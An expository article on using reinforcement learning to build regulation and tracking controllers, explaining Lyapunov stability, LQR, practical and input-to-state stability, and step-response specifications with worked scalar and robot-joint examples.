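# Reinforcement Learning for Regulation and Tracking: Why Stability Is Guaranteed Before Deployment

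## Regulation, tracking and reinforcement learning in common terms

Control engineering makes machines and processes behave as intended by measuring what they do and acting on them in response. Two of its standard tasks are regulation, or holding a quantity at a fixed target, and tracking, or making a quantity follow a moving target. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. The reward can measure closeness to a target, so reinforcement learning can produce controllers for both tasks. Researchers have trained such controllers for quadrotor drones and for the magnets of fusion reactors. A high total reward does not by itself show that a controller keeps its machine stable, settles it in time or leaves it close enough to the target. Engineers want those properties shown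 before the controller runs on real hardware.

### A thermostat and a robot joint

A household thermostat is a regulator. In the opening example of Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, the outdoor temperature stays at 50 °F and the thermostat's setting changes from 55 to 65 °F at 6 a.m. The thermostat opens the furnace's gas valve when the room is too cold and shuts it once the room is slightly too warm, so the temperature climbs to 65 °F and then cycles in a narrow band around it.

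The plant is the physical system being controlled, here the house and its furnace. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will behave. In a simple model of a house, the room temperature is enough. The input is whatever the controller sets, here the valve. A disturbance is anything that affects the plant but that the controller does not set. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* list opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house as disturbances for a thermostat.

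*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines feedback as a connection between two dynamical systems in which each influences the other. A thermostat and a room form a closed loop because the thermostat controls the heating, which changes the room's temperature, which then determines whether the thermostat turns the heating on or off. A furnace on a fixed timetable would run in open loop, since the room's temperature would not affect when it runs.

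Pearson's chapter compares open-loop and feedback control using a car's cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph. An open-loop controller that divides the desired speed by ten to set the throttle holds 65 mph exactly on a level road but drops to 60 on the hill. A feedback controller that multiplies the speed error by ten loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, but it always runs slightly below the desired speed, by about 0.6 mph on a level road. A stronger reaction to the error would shrink this shortfall in the chapter's arithmetic, which ignores the time a car takes to respond. In a real loop, too strong a reaction can make the error grow with each pass, as when a public-address system squeals because its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. Feedback can therefore destabilise a plant that was stable without it. The chapter calls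 stability an "absolute requirement", whereas it specifies tracking and disturbance rejection only "as closely as possible" or in similar terms.

A robot joint that follows a path is a case of tracking. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, model a single joint of a simulated running robot by the equation

acceleration = τ/I − 2ζω · velocity − ω² · angle + η

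where τ is the motor torque, I the rotational inertia, ζ the friction, ω the joint's natural frequency and η a disturbance that gathers up everything the simple model leaves out. The state now needs two numbers, angle and velocity, because the angle alone does not determine where the joint will be a moment later. The input is the torque. The reference is the desired angle at each instant, for example the joint's part in a running gait.

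Both examples fit one template. Time advances in steps, x is the current state, u the input, w the disturbance and x' the next state:

x' = f(x, u, w)

A controller is a rule π that maps the measured state, and the reference if there is one, to the input. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feedback controller" and "policy" as two names for this rule. We write the plant as x' = f(x, u) when the argument doesn't involve the disturbance.

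### Turning tracking into regulation

A tracking problem becomes a regulation problem once the target is zero error. The algebra is shortest for a linear plant, x' = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices. Let z be the reference, and suppose that some input v would keep the plant exactly on it, so that z' = Az + Bv. Write e = x − z for the error and c = u − v for the correction to the input. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

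e' = Ae + Bc

which has the same form as the original plant. A rule c = −Ke that drives the state of the original plant to zero will therefore drive the tracking error to zero as well, and the complete controller is u = v − K(x − z). Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, carries out the same derivation in continuous time and separates the jobs of the two terms. The feedforward input v sustains the desired motion, and the feedback term corrects departures from it. A robot arm needs a non-zero torque merely to hold its posture against gravity; leave out v and the arm sags to a resting place away from its target. Some references admit no suitable v at all. No policy can follow those exactly, however cleverly anyone optimises it, and the designer must change the reference or accept an error.

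With a nonlinear plant the reference does not cancel. The error then obeys e' = f(e + z, u) − z', which still contains z, so the same error can call for different inputs at different points on the path. *Fast and Optimal Adaptive Tracking Control* describes such error dynamics as nonautonomous, meaning that they depend on time as well as on the error. *Fast and Optimal Adaptive Tracking Control* (2022) removes the dependence by extending the state vector. If the reference moves by a fixed rule z' = g(z), the pair (e, z) is a state in its own right:

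e' = f(e + z, u) − g(z),  z' = g(z)

Tracking now means regulating the e part of this larger state to zero, whatever the value of z. An arbitrary path may not follow such a rule, in which case the state can include a window of the path's upcoming points instead. In *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024), the enlarged state consists of the plant's state and the next H points of the reference, and the window moves forward one point at every step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the tracking controller without being modified for moving targets.

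### Reinforcement learning in the same notation

Reinforcement learning adds a score to the plant and the policy. At each step the learner receives a reward r(x, u), which for control tasks is usually a cost with its sign reversed. A thermostat's cost might be the squared temperature error plus a small charge for gas; a room at 62 °F with a setting of 65 and the furnace off then earns −9. The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory,

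r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Discounting keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite, though it also plays down the distant future, sometimes so far that the optimal policy is an unstable one.

The value function V(x) of a policy is the expected return when the plant starts in state x and follows the policy from there. In a plant without randomness, it satisfies the Bellman equation, V(x) = r(x, u) + γV(x') with u = π(x), so the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state x'. The action-value function Q(x, u) is the return from applying input u now and following the policy afterwards. If another input has a higher Q value in state x than the policy's current choice, the policy can switch to it there. Dynamic programming,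 from which both fields developed, alternates between evaluating a policy in this way and improving it.

Control theory and reinforcement learning differ more in terminology than in mathematics. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a short glossary for readers who know only one field's terms, and Vernade and colleagues and Schoellig and colleagues provide more equivalent terms.

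| Reinforcement learning | Control |
|---|---|
| agent | controller that adapts from data |
| environment | plant and everything that acts on it |
| action | input, or control |
| reward | cost with the sign reversed |
| value function, to maximise | cost-to-go, to minimise |
| random transition x → x' | function f with a disturbance |
| episodic task | batch control |

Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are separate runs from a starting state to a stopping condition. Schoellig and colleagues train a policy to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it there. The policy can push left, push right or do nothing, and an episode ends if the cart leaves its stretch of track. With a small probability, the learner picks a push at random instead of following its current policy. This is called exploration, and without it the learner might never find a better input than those it already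 chooses. The random pushes also spoil some episodes, and performance can get worse during training before it improves.

Many algorithms for continuous inputs such as torques follow the actor-critic scheme. The actor is the policy, typically a neural network, and the critic is another network that estimates Q. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, input, reward and next state. It moves the critic's estimate for that state and input towards the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the actor towards inputs with higher estimated Q. Vernade and colleagues apply one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, to the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints whose task is to run as far as it can in a set time. The robot can run after about 200,000 steps of experience. The task does not prescribe a path for the joints, whereas regulation and tracking specify a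 target state or trajectory.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Both fields test their ideas on the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant is linear, x' = Ax + Bu, the target is zero, and the cost of each step is

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target and R the price of effort; Q may leave some directions free of charge, but every non-zero input must cost something. The problem is to find the policy with the lowest total cost over an endless run, without discounting. When a stabilising solution exists, the optimal input is linear in the state, u = −Kx, and the lowest attainable cost from x is a quadratic, xᵀPx.

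A plant with a single state shows how the answer comes out. Take x' = 2x + u, so that the state doubles at every step if left alone, and charge x² + u² per step. Suppose that the lowest cost from x is px². The Bellman equation then reads

px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + p(2x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2px/(1 + p). Substituting this back gives p² − 4p − 1 = 0, whose positive root is p = 2 + √5, or about 4.24. The optimal policy is therefore u ≈ −1.62x, and the closed loop is x' ≈ 0.38x. The state, which doubled at each step without control, now shrinks by more than 60%. Penalizing effort a hundred times more heavily weakens the feedback only to about −1.50x, and the state still halves at each step. The feedback cannot weaken much further, because a policy that let the state keep growing would have infinite total cost.

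In this example, minimizing the cost also stabilized the plant. The same is true of LQR in general under suitable conditions, and the optimal cost even serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady decrease proves that the state converges. Without those conditions, an optimal controller can fail to stabilize the plant. Lee gives an example with two states, one of which grows exponentially unless the controller intervenes, and a cost that depends only on the other. If the growing state starts at one and the other at zero, doing nothing achieves the lowest possible cost, zero, while the plant diverges.

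Control textbooks solve LQR with A and B known. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) uses the version with unknown dynamics as a case study for comparing learning methods because it is perhaps the simplest and best-studied problem in optimal control. In a later lecture post, *Reticulating Splines*, he points out that gradient descent also solves LQR, by simulating the current policy, working out how sensitive the total cost is to each control decision, adjusting and repeating. The same method extends to nonlinear plants and other costs. In his view, reinforcement learning for robots is still optimal control, except that people now leave the equations of motion to a simulator.

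### Learning with and without a model

Model-free learning adjusts the policy, the value estimates or both directly from recorded experience, without estimating f. Model-based learning first estimates f, then uses the estimate to generate extra practice data or to predict the effects of possible inputs before choosing one. For example, a model-free thermostat would try out valve settings over many cold nights, while a model-based one would use some of those nights to estimate how fast the house warms and cools, then plan its valve settings from that estimate.

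The boundary is less clear in practice, because much model-free training takes place in a simulator, which contains a detailed model that the algorithm samples from but does not otherwise use. Control engineers use models mainly to prove that the closed loop is stable, whereas Schoellig and colleagues observe that model-based reinforcement learning mostly uses them to learn from less data. Their overview table lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

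### The best score and the stated requirement

*Stabilization Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a search for an extremum, the policy with the lowest cost or highest return. A specification instead sets a requirement that a policy either meets or fails, regardless of how other policies score. For instance, a room starting at any temperature between 40 and 80 °F must come within one degree of the setting in an hour or less and stay there.

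A policy can have the better average return and still lose control from some starting states. Suppose policy A earns −1 from 99 of 100 starting states and −50 from the other, where it loses control and the episode ends, while policy B earns −2 from all of them and never fails. A has the better average, −1.49 against −2, so a search for the highest expected return will select it. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on synthesising verified controllers, notes that in safety-critical uses the worst case often matters more than the average.

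Maximising the return can also conflict with reaching the goal unless the reward favours reaching it, as *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) warns. For quadrotors, *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) finds it particularly hard to translate requirements such as settling time and steady-state error into elements of the learning problem. A thermostat measures its error for as long as it runs, but *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) points out that the reward is not computed during deployment, so it cannot serve as a check once training ends.

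Reinforcement learning returns the highest-scoring policy it finds, but the engineer who has to install it wants to know whether that particular policy meets the stated requirements on the specific plant.

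## What stability means and how it is proved

Stability is a property of the closed loop, so a claim about it concerns one plant running with one fixed policy. The one-state plant from the LQR example, x' = 2x + u with its target at zero, can illustrate most of the possible outcomes. With u = 0, the error doubles at every step, so an error of 0.001 grows past 1 after ten steps. With u = −1.5x, the closed loop becomes x' = 0.5x, and an error of 1 shrinks to just under 0.001 in ten steps. Under other policies, the state may stay bounded without settling, or it may settle only from some starting points. Control theory has a separate term for each case.

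### Staying close and converging

The weakest property is boundedness, which means the distance from the target never exceeds some finite limit. For example, a policy might do nothing while |x| is below 1 and apply −1.5x otherwise. An error of 0.001 then doubles repeatedly until it reaches 1.024, drops to 0.512, and alternates between those two values forever. The state stays bounded even though the error has grown about a thousandfold.

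Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, rules out such growth. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call the target stable if for every ε > 0, however small, there is a δ > 0 such that

|x₀| < δ implies |xₜ| < ε at every later step t.

The state therefore stays as close as required if it starts close enough. The policy above fails this test for ε = 1 because no nonzero starting error is small enough. The policy u = −x passes because it makes the closed loop x' = x, so the error never changes and δ = ε works.

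A target is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. Convergence alone does not imply Lyapunov stability. Consider a policy that does nothing while |x| is below 1, so that the error doubles at each step, and applies −2x otherwise, which takes the error exactly to zero. An error of 0.001 doubles ten times to 1.024 before the policy corrects it. Every trajectory reaches the target, but any non-zero error below 1, however small, first grows to at least 1, so the target is not Lyapunov stable. On a real machine, sensor noise would keep moving the state off zero, and each time the error would grow to at least 1 again.

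Smooth equations can behave the same way without the sudden switch in this policy. Bondarev (2022), in *An Example of Contrasting Combination to Stability and Instability Properties*, constructed smooth, time-varying equations whose solutions all tend to zero, although every non-zero solution at some point moves more than 1 away from it. In the scalar example, the problem shows in the convergence times, which grow without limit as the start moves closer to the target. *Non-coercive Lyapunov functions for infinite-dimensional systems* (2016) contrasts plain attraction with uniform attraction, in which one deadline covers every start in a ball around the target. Uniform attraction implies stability if the equilibrium is also robust.

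Exponential stability sets a minimum speed. It requires constants k and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that

|xₜ| ≤ k|x₀|ρᵗ

for all starts near the target. The policy u = −1.5x satisfies this with k = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Asymptotic stability alone permits a crawl. Under u = −2x + x/(1 + |x|), a state that starts at 1 runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and it needs 999 steps to get down to 0.001.

### Where the guarantee holds

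The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. For x' = 0.5x it is the whole line, but a limit on the input shrinks it. If the actuator can only apply inputs between −1 and 1, the policy's input of −1.5x is clipped to that range. A state at 0.99 then moves to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36, and halves at each step after that. A state at 1.01 moves to 1.02, then 1.04, and keeps moving away from the target. The region of attraction is now |x| < 1, and no policy could enlarge it, because from any x above 1 even the strongest input toward the target leaves the state at 2x − 1, which is further out than x.

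Asymptotic stability, without further qualification, is local. It guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of the target, but that neighbourhood may be any size. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, distinguishes it from stability "in the large", which holds on a set fixed in advance, and from global stability, which holds from every state. The clipped loop is stable in the large on the range from −0.9 to 0.9, but not globally. Its resting points at 1 and −1 are enough to rule out global stability, because a globally stable target must be the only equilibrium (*Necessary condition on Lyapunov functions*, 2014). A specification usually requires stability in the large. A thermostat, for example, has to recover from any temperature in a stated range, and a proof of local stability might cover only a fraction of a degree.

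### Lyapunov's proof

Simulation can test only finitely many starting states. Lyapunov's method covers all of them at once, without computing any trajectories, by means of a function V that measures how far the state still has to go. With V = x² and the closed loop x' = 0.5x,

V(x') − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²

so V falls at every step unless the state is already at the target. The usual physical picture is energy: friction drains a rolling ball of its kinetic energy until it stops.

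Let the closed loop be x' = f(x), with f and V continuous. Suppose that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, grows without limit far from the target, and satisfies V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state except the target. Then the target is globally asymptotically stable. The following proof adapts the one in Bof and colleagues.

1. A small V means a small error. Pick any ε > 0, and let α be the smallest value that V takes at distance ε or more from the target. The assumptions make α positive, so any state with V below α lies closer than ε.
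2. The state stays close. V is continuous and zero at the target, so there is a δ such that V is below α whenever |x| < δ. A trajectory that starts there begins with V below α, V never rises, and by step 1 the state stays within ε for ever. This is Lyapunov stability.
3. V runs down to zero. Along a trajectory V keeps falling but cannot become negative, so it approaches some limit c. Suppose that c were positive. The trajectory would then remain among the states where V lies between c and its starting value. These states form a closed, bounded set that excludes the target, so the drop in V has a smallest value m > 0 on it. Losing at least m at every step, V would eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence c = 0.
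4. The error vanishes. Since V tends to zero, it eventually drops below the α belonging to any chosen ε, and by step 1 the error drops below ε.

Step 3 needs f to be continuous. Suppose a policy applies −1.5x up to x = 1 and 0.5 − 1.5x above it. Starting from 2, the state moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. V = x² falls at every step, but by less each time, and the state never gets below 1. Policies that choose from a short list of inputs, like the one that pushes a cart left, right or not at all, have such jumps. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) avoids this problem by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed amount Δ at each step outside a goal region, so the state must enter the region within V(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up.

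That bound can be loose. If x' = 0.5x, the state starts at 1 and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1, then V falls by at least 0.0075 per step outside the goal. This gives a limit of 134 steps, but the state reaches the goal in four. We get the exact number by using the fact that V loses three-quarters of its value at each step. More generally, if V lies between two positive multiples of |x|² and loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step, the target is exponentially stable.

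V also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. If the states with V(x) ≤ c form a bounded set, and V falls everywhere on it except at the target, the whole set lies in the region, because a trajectory could leave the set only if V rose. For the clipped policy, x² falls whenever 0 < |x| < 1, so every c below 1 qualifies, and together these sets cover the full region.

### The matrix inequality for linear plants

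A linear plant with the policy u = −Kx has the closed loop x' = Mx, where M = A − BK. The natural candidate is V = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. Its change over one step is xᵀ(MᵀPM − P)x, so V proves stability if

P ≻ 0 and MᵀPM − P ≺ 0

where ≻ 0 means that xᵀPx is positive for every non-zero x, and ≺ 0 that the corresponding expression is negative. With one state and u = −1.5x the second condition reads 0.25p − p < 0, which any positive p satisfies. With u = 0 it reads 4p − p < 0, which none does.

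Finding P only requires choosing any Q ≻ 0 and solving MᵀPM − P = −Q, a set of linear equations in the entries of P. Bof and colleagues prove that a solution P ≻ 0 exists exactly when every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below 1, so this test identifies every stable linear closed loop.

The plain distance to the target often will not do as V. Let a fading disturbance b act on the scalar plant, so that under u = −1.5a the closed loop is

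a' = 0.5a + 2b,  b' = 0.5b

Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, the state (a, b) moves to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125). Its distance from the target more than doubles before it shrinks, so a² + b² is not a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function that does work is a² + 8b², whose values along this trajectory are 8, 6, 4.5 and about 2.4. The loop is exponentially stable, with a constant k above 1 to allow for the initial rise in distance.

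### Why nonlinear plants are harder

A stable target nearly always has a Lyapunov function V. Kellett surveys the converse theorems that prove this, but their constructions tend to require knowing what the engineer wants to find out. In one proof, Bof and colleagues define V(x) as the sum of the squared distances from the target over the next N steps from x. Computing it requires the trajectory from every x, and Lyapunov's method was attractive because it didn't need trajectories. No general method for finding V replaces the linear equations for P, and nobody knows in advance whether V is a quadratic, a higher-degree polynomial or a function with no simple formula.

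Linearising the plant around its target gives a quadratic V that works near the target, but it doesn't show how far away V still works. For example, the clipped policy's linearisation is x' = 0.5x, which gives no information about the boundary at 1.

A candidate Lyapunov function V must decrease at every state in a continuum, and checking this normally requires a model. Without one, a learner would have to try all possible pairs of consecutive states, as Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*. Perkins and Barto also note that convergence is undecidable for systems with infinitely many states, so no algorithm can settle it in every case, because even simple-looking systems can simulate a general-purpose computer. A failed search for V therefore does not show that the loop is unstable. Reinforcement learning suggests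 two candidates, the optimal value function with its sign reversed and a neural network trained to be a Lyapunov function, though each needs its own conditions or checks.

### Disturbances and errors that never vanish

Many useful controllers never bring the error to zero. Suppose the actuator moves only in increments of 0.1, so the policy rounds −1.5x to the nearest tenth. At x = 0.02 the command is −0.03, which rounds to zero, and the error doubles to 0.04. The command is now −0.06, which rounds to −0.1 and sends the state to −0.02. The same steps then repeat with the signs reversed, so the state cycles through 0.02, 0.04, −0.02 and −0.04 forever. The target is neither asymptotically nor Lyapunov stable, because small errors grow until the command is large enough to round to a nonzero value. With increments of 0.01, the oscillation is ten times smaller.

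This loop is practically stable, meaning that trajectories converge to a neighbourhood of the target that can be made small by tuning, here by making the increments smaller. *A Characterization of Semiglobal, Practical, Asymptotic Stability for Gain-Parametrized Systems* (Kvaternik, 2019) gives a matching Lyapunov test, in which V must decrease when the state is outside a small ball around the target and may rise by a limited amount when it is inside. With increments of size q, the rounding error is at most q/2, and x² decreases whenever |x| exceeds q.

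An imprecise policy has the same effect as a coarse actuator. A neural network that approximates −1.5x to within 0.05 eventually holds the error to about 0.1 or less, but the error may never reach zero. de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, consider exact convergence practically impossible to guarantee with neural networks, and *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2024) offers a proof that reinforcement learning algorithms typically guarantee only practical stability. Whether that is enough depends on the width of the error band and the application; half a degree, for example, is narrow enough for a thermostat.

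Input-to-state stability relates the remaining error to the size of the disturbance. With x' = 2x + u + w and u = −1.5x,

|xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2 max|w|

The first term fades, and the second is proportional to the largest disturbance. In the general form, given in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), one term depends on the starting error and dies out, and a second term, added to it, grows with the disturbance and is zero without one. The Lyapunov condition also gains a term for the disturbance. Here V = x² changes by at most −0.5x² + 2w² per step, so it falls whenever |x| is more than twice |w|.

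A nonlinear loop can be globally asymptotically stable and still lack this property. Under u = −x − x/(1 + |x|), the closed loop is x' = x − x/(1 + |x|), and x² decreases from every non-zero state. But each step moves the state toward zero by less than 1, so a constant disturbance of 1 pushes it from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.9 and so on without limit.

Stability guarantees are weaker under random disturbances such as Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. At every step, there is some fixed chance that the noise is large enough to push the state out of any given bounded set, so Culbertson and colleagues conclude that the probability of staying inside forever is zero. One can instead bound the state with high probability over a finite number of steps, or prove recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to a bounded set. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal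 Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a practical form of recurrence with the discount factor as the tuning parameter.

In the definition Han and colleagues use, a loop is mean-square stable if its expected squared distance from the target converges to zero from every starting point within some radius, and globally so if this holds from every starting point. Persistent noise prevents this convergence. For example, if w is independent at each step with mean zero and variance σ², the expected value of x² under u = −1.5x converges to 4σ²/3, so the loop is only mean-square bounded.

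If the noise instead fades with the error, almost every trajectory can converge even while the expected squared error grows. Suppose each command is lost with probability p, and the state doubles when a command is lost and halves otherwise. The expected square then changes by a factor of 4p + 0.25(1 − p) per step, which is below 1 only if p < 0.2. At p = 0.3 it grows by 37.5% per step, yet almost every trajectory converges because halvings outnumber doublings in the long run. The average still grows because rare runs of lost commands produce errors large enough to dominate it.

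### A reference that keeps moving

For tracking, the definitions apply to the error e = x − z, and zero error must be an equilibrium at every moment. The scalar plant stays on its reference if the feedforward input is z' − 2z. Adding the feedback −1.5e gives e' = 0.5e, however the reference moves.

This policy must know the next reference point. One that assumes that the reference will stay put uses the feedforward −z, and the error then obeys

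e' = 0.5e − (z' − z)

If the reference climbs by 0.1 per step, the state ends up trailing it by 0.2. The reference's motion acts as a disturbance, so the right guarantee is input-to-state stability. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag includes tracking signals among the inputs the theory covers. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) proves this kind of bound for its policies: the error stays in a set whose required size depends on the fourth derivative of the reference.

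The guarantee should also not weaken over time. Suppose a policy with slowly weakening feedback multiplies the error by t/(t + 1) at step t. Every error converges to zero, but one that appears at step 10 takes 10 steps to halve, and one that appears at step 1,000 takes 1,000. Uniform asymptotic stability rules this out by requiring the same δ and the same convergence times for every starting time. The Lyapunov function may then depend on time, but Bof and colleagues require it to lie between two fixed functions of the error, each zero at zero error and positive elsewhere. At every step it must also fall by at least the value of another fixed function of that kind, so the required drop depends only on the error.

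Incremental input-to-state stability does not depend on a particular reference trajectory. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) defines it as requiring any two trajectories to approach each other, up to a distance set by the difference between their inputs. If the desired motion is a trajectory of the closed loop, all other trajectories under the same inputs converge to it.

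### Safety and the convergence of training

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety as never entering an unsafe set. Stability does not guarantee safety. Under u = −1.5x, a state that starts at 1 moves to 0.5 at the next step, which is a failure if the states between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe. A policy can also be safe without being stable. For example, a policy that does nothing when |x| < 1 and halves the state otherwise keeps every state that starts in |x| < 2 within that range, but its target is unstable. A Lyapunov function V can help with safety because if V never rises on a set of the form V(x) ≤ c, no trajectory can leave that set. If the set also contains no unsafe states, every trajectory that starts in it is safe.

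Convergence in training concerns the policy's parameters rather than the plant's state. If the algorithm learns k in u = −kx, the closed loop is x' = (2 − k)x, which is asymptotically stable only for k between 1 and 3. Training might converge to k = 0.9, and the error would then grow by 10% per step. Or k might keep varying between 1.2 and 1.8 and never converge, even though every policy in that range stabilises the plant. Han and colleagues make the same distinction about earlier finite-sample theory, which bounded the return or the progress of learning but did not address the plant's state. The word "stable" can describe either training or the plant. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021), for instance, applies input-to-state stability to gradient-based training.

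A stability guarantee for the learned policy may not cover the exploration used to learn it. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) states that its method may apply unstable control laws while it explores. Under its theorem, if the optimal policy keeps the state mean-square bounded, the probability that the learned policy does too approaches 1 as exploration continues.

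## What engineers specify beyond stability

A stable controller can still be useless. A thermostat set to 65 °F can be stable even if it takes a week to warm the room, heats it to 90 °F on the way, or settles at 60 °F. A specification therefore also limits how long the state may take to reach the target, how far it may overshoot and how large an error may remain. It usually sets how far the real plant may differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable.

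### Speed, overshoot and settling

Engineers often measure speed with a step response. They make the target jump by a fixed amount while the plant is at rest, then record how the output moves to the new value. The rise time, as the University of Illinois teaches it, is the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. The overshoot is how far the output goes past the target, as a percentage of the jump. The settling time is the time after which the output stays within a stated band, commonly 2% or 5%, and the steady-state error is any gap between the output and the target that remains after that.

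A system can reach its target quickly but take much longer to settle there. The control-performance handbook of the European space standards body, ECSS (2010), gives an example in which the response first reaches its target after 198 seconds, peaks at 1.55 times the commanded change, and takes 1,350 seconds to settle within 3%.

The robot joint that Vernade and colleagues model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the joint has no friction or stiffness of its own, so that the policy's torque supplies both:

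acceleration = ω²(r − angle) − 2ζω · velocity

Here r is the desired angle, ω sets the speed of the response, and ζ is the damping ratio, which sets how quickly oscillations die out. If r jumps from 0 to 1 and ζ is below 1, the angle follows

angle(t) = 1 − e^(−ζωt) [cos(ω_d t) + (ζ/√(1−ζ²)) sin(ω_d t)],  with ω_d = ω√(1−ζ²)

The first peak comes at t = π/ω_d, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is −1. The overshoot is therefore exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)), which depends on the damping alone. The oscillation shrinks in proportion to e^(−ζωt), which is down to 1.8% when ζωt = 4. This gives the usual estimate of 4/(ζω) for settling within 2%, and Toronto Metropolitan University derives 3/(ζω) for the 5% band in the same way. With ω = 10 radians per second, two values of ζ give very different joints:

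| | ζ = 0.2 | ζ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise time | 0.12 s | 0.21 s |
| Overshoot | 53% | 4.6% |
| Settling time (2%) | 2.0 s | 0.6 s |

The lightly damped joint reaches the target first but settles last. Too much damping also slows settling. With ζ = 2, the joint never overshoots but takes about 1.5 seconds to settle. The formula would wrongly give 0.2 seconds, because it applies only to responses that oscillate. Course notes from the University of Illinois add that these estimates are accurate only for second-order systems without zeros (extra terms by which the input's rate of change also affects the output). For larger systems that two slow modes dominate, the estimates serve as rough guides.

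A pass-or-fail limit can also separate two nearly identical responses. At ζ = 0.70, the overshoot stays inside the 5% band, so the joint settles when it first enters the band, after 0.29 seconds. At ζ = 0.68, the overshoot is 5.4%, and the settling time rises to 0.47 seconds. According to the University of Illinois notes, the two curves look almost the same, and the difference matters only if 105% is a critical value.

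### Why the requirements conflict

Raising ω from 10 to 20 halves every time in the table and leaves the overshoot unchanged. But at the moment of the step the policy commands an acceleration of ω², which rises from 100 to 400 radians per second squared, so the initial torque also quadruples. The size of the inputs is called control effort. A specification may limit the peak input, or a cost function may penalize the squared inputs, as in LQR. If the motor cannot deliver the torque, it will clip the command, and the formulas above will no longer hold.

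Other requirements depend on how fast a disturbance varies, so engineers state them by frequency. The loop gain L is a complex number that describes how much a sine wave of a given frequency is scaled and shifted in time when it passes once through the controller and the plant. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + L), so where L = 9, a tenth of the effect remains. This reduction is called disturbance rejection. The same factor gives the tracking error as a fraction of the reference. ECSS defines bandwidth as the range of frequencies over which feedback significantly changes the plant's behaviour, and in practice engineers often use the range where |L| is at least 1.

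Sensor noise limits how large the loop gain L should be. Noise enters the measurement, so the plant follows a fraction L/(1 + L) of it. This fraction and the fraction of a disturbance that remains under feedback, 1/(1 + L), always add up to 1. When L = 9, feedback removes 90% of a disturbance but makes the plant follow 90% of the noise. Designers usually make L large at low frequencies, where most references and disturbances lie, and small at high frequencies, where the noise is.

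### Integral action

Feedback that reacts only to the present error leaves an offset under a constant disturbance. Take the scalar plant with a constant push of 0.1 and its target at zero:

x' = 2x + u + 0.1

Under u = −1.5x, the state settles at x = 0.2, the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.1. It can't settle at zero because the policy would apply no input there, leaving nothing to oppose the push. With a general gain k, the offset is 0.1/(k − 1). Stability requires k below 3, so no stable proportional policy can get the offset below 0.05. Pearson's cruise control runs slightly slow for the same reason.

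Integral action adds up the error over time and feeds back the sum as well. Let the sum be s, with s' = s + x, and let the policy be

u = −1.5x − 0.1s

With x and s both starting at 0, the push raises the error to 0.165 at the third step. By then the sum is growing, and its term in the policy brings the error down to 0.023 at the tenth step. The error dips slightly below zero and then converges to zero. The sum converges to 1, where its term contributes −0.1 and exactly cancels the push.

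The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so the closed loop can settle only at zero error. This holds regardless of the plant's exact coefficients, provided the loop is stable, and the policy does not need to measure the disturbance. In this example, any integral gain between 0 and 0.5 removes the offset, while a larger gain produces growing oscillations. The method also assumes a constant disturbance. If the disturbance grows by 0.01 per step, an error of 0.1 remains because the sum has to keep growing too.

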